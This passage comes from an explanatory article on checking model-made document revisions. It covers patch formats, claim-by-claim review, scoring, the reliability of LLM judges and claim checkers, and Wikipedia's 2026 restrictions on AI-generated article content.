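Yang, who developed PatchWrite for a writing tool called Solus, also reports a comparison in which patches preserved the unrelated sentence in all 192 cases and section rewriting preserved it in none. The section rewriter was a script that changed the sentence every time, so the result doesn't measure how often models damage a section.

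The format of a patch can cause errors. With many editing tools, the model supplies a passage to find and its replacement. If the passage to find occurs more than once, the program may change the wrong one. An instruction to replace "12" with "18" in the museum article could alter a date instead of the gallery count. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) applied 97 correct edits, so any failure had to come from the format. Find-and-replace got 11 wrong, all because the passage to find appeared more than once. Patches that identify the place by line number avoided these errors but used 17% to 64% more tokens.

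The main disadvantage of patches is that they make it easy to overlook dependent claims. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an edit to a theorem in a 10,000-token paper. Patching only the theorem leaves six other passages out of date, while a full rewrite risks unwanted changes anywhere in the paper. Their system, LEDGER, would look up the linked passages, read about 1,200 tokens and replace seven paragraphs. This is a worked example, not a measurement. LEDGER's own tests showed that such a system still misses some dependent passages.

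Of these experiments, only the 2021 comparison, in which EDIT5 copied unchanged sentences instead of rewriting them, gave one model the same document and evidence and varied only how much it had to write. The case for patches therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence, but it is reasonably strong for updates that affect only a few claims. The model should first search the whole document for sentences that depend on the new fact, then write a separate patch for each. A full rewrite makes more sense when the document needs reorganising, since most of its text has to change anyway.

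## Checking a revision before accepting it

A reviewer usually sees a revision as a set of highlighted changes. These show what the model added, removed or reworded, but not the outdated claims it left alone, so the reviewer has to check the unchanged text as well.

### A procedure in five steps

A program can do the first step alone, and the last takes the most judgment.

1. Compare the old text with the new one, using a program that marks every difference. The editor model's own summary of its changes is no substitute, because it may leave out a sentence that the model altered by accident.
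2. Split each changed passage into atomic claims. "A $40 million wing opened in May 2026" makes at least two, and a reviewer who judges the sentence as a whole may let the price through along with the date.
3. Find the passage that supports each claim, and compare the subject, number, date and degree of certainty. If the model only moved or reworded a claim, its support may be in the old document.
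4. List the old claims that no longer appear, and look for evidence that justifies each removal.
5. Take each item of evidence in turn and read the rest of the document with it in mind, looking for sentences it has made false. This reading also shows whether the revision left out anything important.

In the museum example, checking each claim for support exposes the $40 million price, which appears nowhere in the evidence, and the wrong year, because the evidence puts the 450,000 visitors in 2025. The revision also dropped the old claims about the 12 galleries, the 200,000 visitors and the city council's role. The evidence justifies removing the two figures but not the council's role. A reviewer who reads the article with 450,000 in mind should notice that this number contradicts the sentence about never reaching a quarter of a million.

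The last step is the slowest because ten items of evidence and a document of 200 sentences make 2,000 pairs to check. A model can suggest candidate pairs, but the best editor in *EditPropBench* missed about 30% of the indirect updates, and a model checking its own revision may miss the same sentences again. Kruthof recommends pairing the editor with a separate search for dependent claims, a record of dependencies, or human review.

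### Scoring the museum revision

The checks give three scores. The first is the share of added or changed claims that the evidence or the old article supports. The second is the share of required changes that the revision makes correctly, and the third is the share of unaffected claims that it keeps.

The faulty revision adds or changes four claims. The evidence supports the 18 galleries and the opening of the new wing in May 2026, but not the price or the attendance figure for 2026. Of the three old claims that needed to change (the gallery count, the visitor figure and the attendance record), only the gallery count is now right. The opening year and the council's role should both have stayed, but only the opening year did.

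The table compares this revision with the correct one and with two trivial strategies.

| Version | Added or changed claims supported | Required changes correct | Unaffected claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty revision | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Old article, unchanged | none added | 0 of 3 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Evidence alone, old article discarded | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
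| Correct revision | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Averaging the scores would be a mistake because it would rank discarding the old article (67%) above the faulty revision (44%), even though discarding the article loses everything that should have stayed.

A similarity score for the whole document is even more misleading. Suppose the article has 95 other sentences that the evidence doesn't affect, and each claim about the museum has its own sentence, except that the gallery count and the new wing share one. The correct revision then has 99 sentences. The faulty revision reproduces 97 of them: the 95 other sentences, the opening year and the new gallery count. The unchanged old article also reproduces 97, because it has the council's role instead of the new gallery count. A bad revision and no revision therefore both score 98%. Counting matching words would penalize the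 errors even less, since the wrong attendance sentence may differ from the right one by a single digit.

The share of unaffected claims kept has a similar weakness in a long document. With the 95 other sentences included, losing the council's role lowers the share only to 99% (96 of 97), so a reviewer also needs a list of the missing claims.

### Asking a model to judge the whole document

Laban and colleagues tested whether general-purpose measures could replace the field-specific comparisons in DELEGATE-52, their test of repeated edits. They ranked 9,851 edited documents by each measure and calculated how closely the order matched that of the field-specific scores, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. GPT-5.4 rated how similar two documents were in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ratings scored 0.63 for agreement with the field-specific order.

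Many of these documents were easy to judge because they were much shorter or longer than the original. For the roughly 4,600 whose length was within 20% of the original's, GPT-5.4's correlation fell to 0.47. Squaring this gives 22% of the variance in the field-specific scores, which is the basis for the paper's statement that general measures captured at most 25%. That limit applies only to these harder documents; the same calculation for the full sample gives 40%. The lower figure is more relevant because a revision that needs careful checking is usually about as long as the original. Simple measures based on shared characters or words had correlations of about 0.40 on the harder documents, not far below GPT-5.4's.

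The measures based on shared text gave low scores to harmless rewording, while the model judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. The judges' mistake is worse for someone deciding whether to accept a revision, because a human reader is also likely to miss those errors. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the field-specific scores aren't perfect either. Newer models may be better judges than GPT-5.4.

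### Asking about one sentence at a time

In *EditPropBench*, the judge answers a much narrower question: does this sentence now state the new fact? Kruthof measured its agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. If both raters answer "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If both answer "yes" 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, and 90% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.05.

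The judge and the outside volunteer had a kappa of 0.87 when rating whether a sentence stated the new fact. That figure is based on only the 30 items, out of 64 in the human test, that had indirect wording and that both had rated on this question. The margin of error runs from 0.68 to 1.00, so agreement was probably good but could have been anywhere from moderately strong to perfect.

Kruthof also gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, prepared cases with known answers. It was right in all 20 cases where it had to decide whether a sentence correctly stated a changed fact, and in 95% of the 60 cases where it had to decide whether a revision had damaged a sentence that should have stayed. When it also had to choose a more detailed label for those 60, such as minor or major damage, its accuracy fell to 70%. The accuracy of two other models also fell, but by less, from 90% to 75% and from about 92%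 to 80%.

These results suggest that narrow questions are easier to judge than overall quality. A judge that rates a whole document has to find every difference, decide which ones matter and combine them into a number. A judge asked about one sentence and one fact avoids most of that work. Laban and colleagues report something similar from a small trial, in which it was easier to judge whether a model had attempted an instruction than whether it had succeeded. However, this is an inference, because the two studies used different judges, documents and measures, and neither asked one judge both kinds of question about the same revisions. Having fewer answers to choose from also raises accuracy by itself.

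A narrow question helps only if somebody knows to ask it. Kruthof's judge received a list of the sentences that should change, which a real document doesn't have. Its kappa on whether a sentence in the indirect wording should have changed at all was only 0.38 with the volunteer and 0.06 with Kruthof. A judge that reliably answers "does this sentence give the right visitor figure?" will still miss the "never" sentence if nobody asks about it.

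### What a claim checker's verdict is worth

Checkers that compare single claims with a source do fairly well in recent tests, but not well enough to be the only check on a revision. The judge in *HalluHard* matched human judgments about 88% of the time. The two judges on the FACTS Grounding leaderboard, which assess whole responses, matched them about three quarters of the time.

Even a checker with 88% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 88% of both supported and unsupported claims, and a revision contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. It would flag 44 of the unsupported claims and miss six, but it would also flag 114 supported claims, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct. The checker that Masimov and colleagues used on cardiology answers had a similar problem, since fewer than half of its first-round rejections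 identified real errors.

A checker is still useful for deciding which claims to review, since reading 158 flagged claims takes much less time than reading 1,000. But automatically deleting everything it flags would be dangerous, because that would remove more than twice as many sound claims as bad ones. Somebody should also sample the claims it accepts, as the doctor did in Masimov's study, to estimate how many errors get through.

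### The reviewer's workload

Martin and Van Durme's method, Knowledge Pull Requests, lists new claims before rewriting a document. To measure how much work its revisions take to review, they counted the separate stretches of changed text that a reviewer would have to approve. The table gives averages per document, and its last column is the number of added tokens divided by the number of edits.

| Document | Method | Separate edits | Added tokens | Added tokens per edit |
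|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Raw text | 14.7 | 1,374 | 93 |
| Wikipedia article | All claims | 25.3 | 898 | 35 |
| Wikipedia article | Filtered claims | 11.2 | 1,299 | 116 |
| Report | Regeneration | 56.1 | 770 | 14 |
| Report | Raw text | 12.5 | 3,091 | 247 |
| Report | Filtered claims | 20.5 | 3,475 | 170 |

On Wikipedia, filtering the claims first required the fewest approvals, less than half as many as giving the model every claim. On reports, filtering required 20.5 approvals, compared with 12.5 for raw text. Regenerating a report required by far the most, because it left only 37% of the old text untouched and scattered new wording throughout.

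The number of new claims would be a better guide to how long a proper check takes than the number of edits. An edit that adds 116 tokens is roughly a paragraph and may contain several claims, each of which needs its own search through the evidence. A reviewer could approve it with one click without checking any of them. Larger edits reduce the number of decisions a reviewer makes but not the amount of reading. The filtered method adds the most facts, so its revisions might take longer to check.

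Martin and Van Durme argue that their list of proposed claims makes review easier, because Wikipedia's edit history records which words changed but not which facts. This is plausible but untested. They say studies with people are needed to show whether the list makes editors faster or more accurate than an ordinary comparison of the two texts.

### What a reviewer misses without opening the sources

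A hurried reviewer may check only that each new sentence has a citation and that the source exists. Wiki Education, which helps students and academics contribute to Wikipedia, found that this check catches little when it examined articles from its own programmes (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*). A detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles as containing AI-written text, and about half of the organisation's staff spent a month reviewing them.

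Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources. More than two thirds failed verification because they contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant-looking source that did not support it. Checking only that the sources exist would therefore have missed most of the faulty articles. The figures count articles, not sentences, so they don't measure what share of the text was wrong. They also come from 2025 or earlier, and they can't show how often articles written by people would fail the same test.

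In an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on 21 October 2026, Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, described AI-written text on Wikipedia that cites real sources but misstates what they contain. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the interview, another volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for mismatches between claims and citations. Lebleu said the tool still makes mistakes.

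The same account gives an example from the group's own page. AI-written paragraphs in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited works in German and French. The works existed but were off-topic, and the French one was about a different species. An English-speaking reviewer who saw foreign titles on a zoological subject could easily have accepted the citations.

The group's cleanup guide tells volunteers to start from suspicious wording, then open the citations and look at the same contributor's other recent additions. It treats AI detector scores only as supporting evidence. Even a very high score isn't valid grounds for the site's fast deletion procedure, partly because people sometimes write in the same style. The score also estimates only whether a model wrote the text, while someone checking a revision needs to know whether its claims are correct and whether anything is missing.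 The museum revision's omission of the city council sentence would matter just as much if a person had made it, and a correct sentence is no worse because a model wrote it.

### Wikipedia's rule against model-written articles

On 20 March 2026, the editors of English Wikipedia adopted a rule that forbids using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". According to Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, such text often violates the encyclopedia's core content policies. Some reports give the vote as 44 to 2, while Futurism gives 40 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch. The new rule also covers additions to existing articles, which includes most revision by a model.

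There are two exceptions. Editors may use models to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate guideline. They may also ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that models can go beyond the request and change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Belem and colleagues measured one form of this and found that paraphrases often made claims more certain.

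The editors soon narrowed the second exception. A week after the vote, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a version that allows only "basic copyedits" instead of refinements. Refining a paragraph can involve rewriting it, which isn't needed to correct its spelling.

Workload was part of the motive for the ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a description of editors as "overwhelmed" by a growing number of reports about AI-written material. Wikipedia's essay on large language models appeals to an informal social contract, under which contributors put enough effort into their edits that others don't have to clean up after them. A model upsets this arrangement because it can produce a paragraph in seconds that takes a volunteer an hour to check.

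The guideline bans only writing with models. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models discusses uses that don't generate content. The German edition adopted its own ban in February with the support of almost two thirds of voters, but it still permits AI-assisted research and error detection, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

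Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP in June 2026 that AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia would not let the agents edit directly "because you can't really trust it enough". He thought newer models invented less but still considered the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

### The case for suggested edits

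The opposing view is that a model should be allowed to write the edit as long as a person approves it. Volunteers can't follow every subject, and an article that nobody updates misleads its readers too. Experienced Wikipedia editors accepted nearly all of WINELL's suggestions, most of them unchanged. A suggestion that shows each new claim beside its source may be easier to check than an ordinary human edit, which often has no list of claims or quotation from the source. Supporters can also argue that if a model can be trusted to find the news, having it draft a sentence adds little risk when somebody reads that sentence before it appears.

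The value of a human review depends largely on how the reviewer reads the revision. The WINELL reviewers did not have to check every claim, and Wiki Education's experience suggests that unsupported claims are likely to get through such a review. The GenAudit study found that showing the evidence next to the text helps, but people using the tool still missed about a fifth of the errors they were looking for.

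The case for suggestions also depends on who checks them. At a company or a museum, the person who asks for a revision often has to answer for the result, and can stop using the model if checking takes longer than writing. On Wikipedia, anyone can submit text and strangers have to check it, so contributors save time by leaving more work to volunteers. A strict rule therefore makes more sense for Wikipedia than for an organisation that reviews its own documents. Limiting the number of suggestions and attaching the supporting passage to each might meet some of the volunteers' objection, but nobody has yet compared this approach with ordinary editing for time and errors.

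Alerts like those Wales describes avoid part of the problem. For the museum article, a model could report that attendance reached 450,000 in 2025, link to the source and list the two sentences that may need to change, leaving a person to write the new text. The model could not then insert a price or the wrong year into the article itself. The person would still have to open the source, since the alert could misreport it, and look for affected sentences that the model had failed to list.
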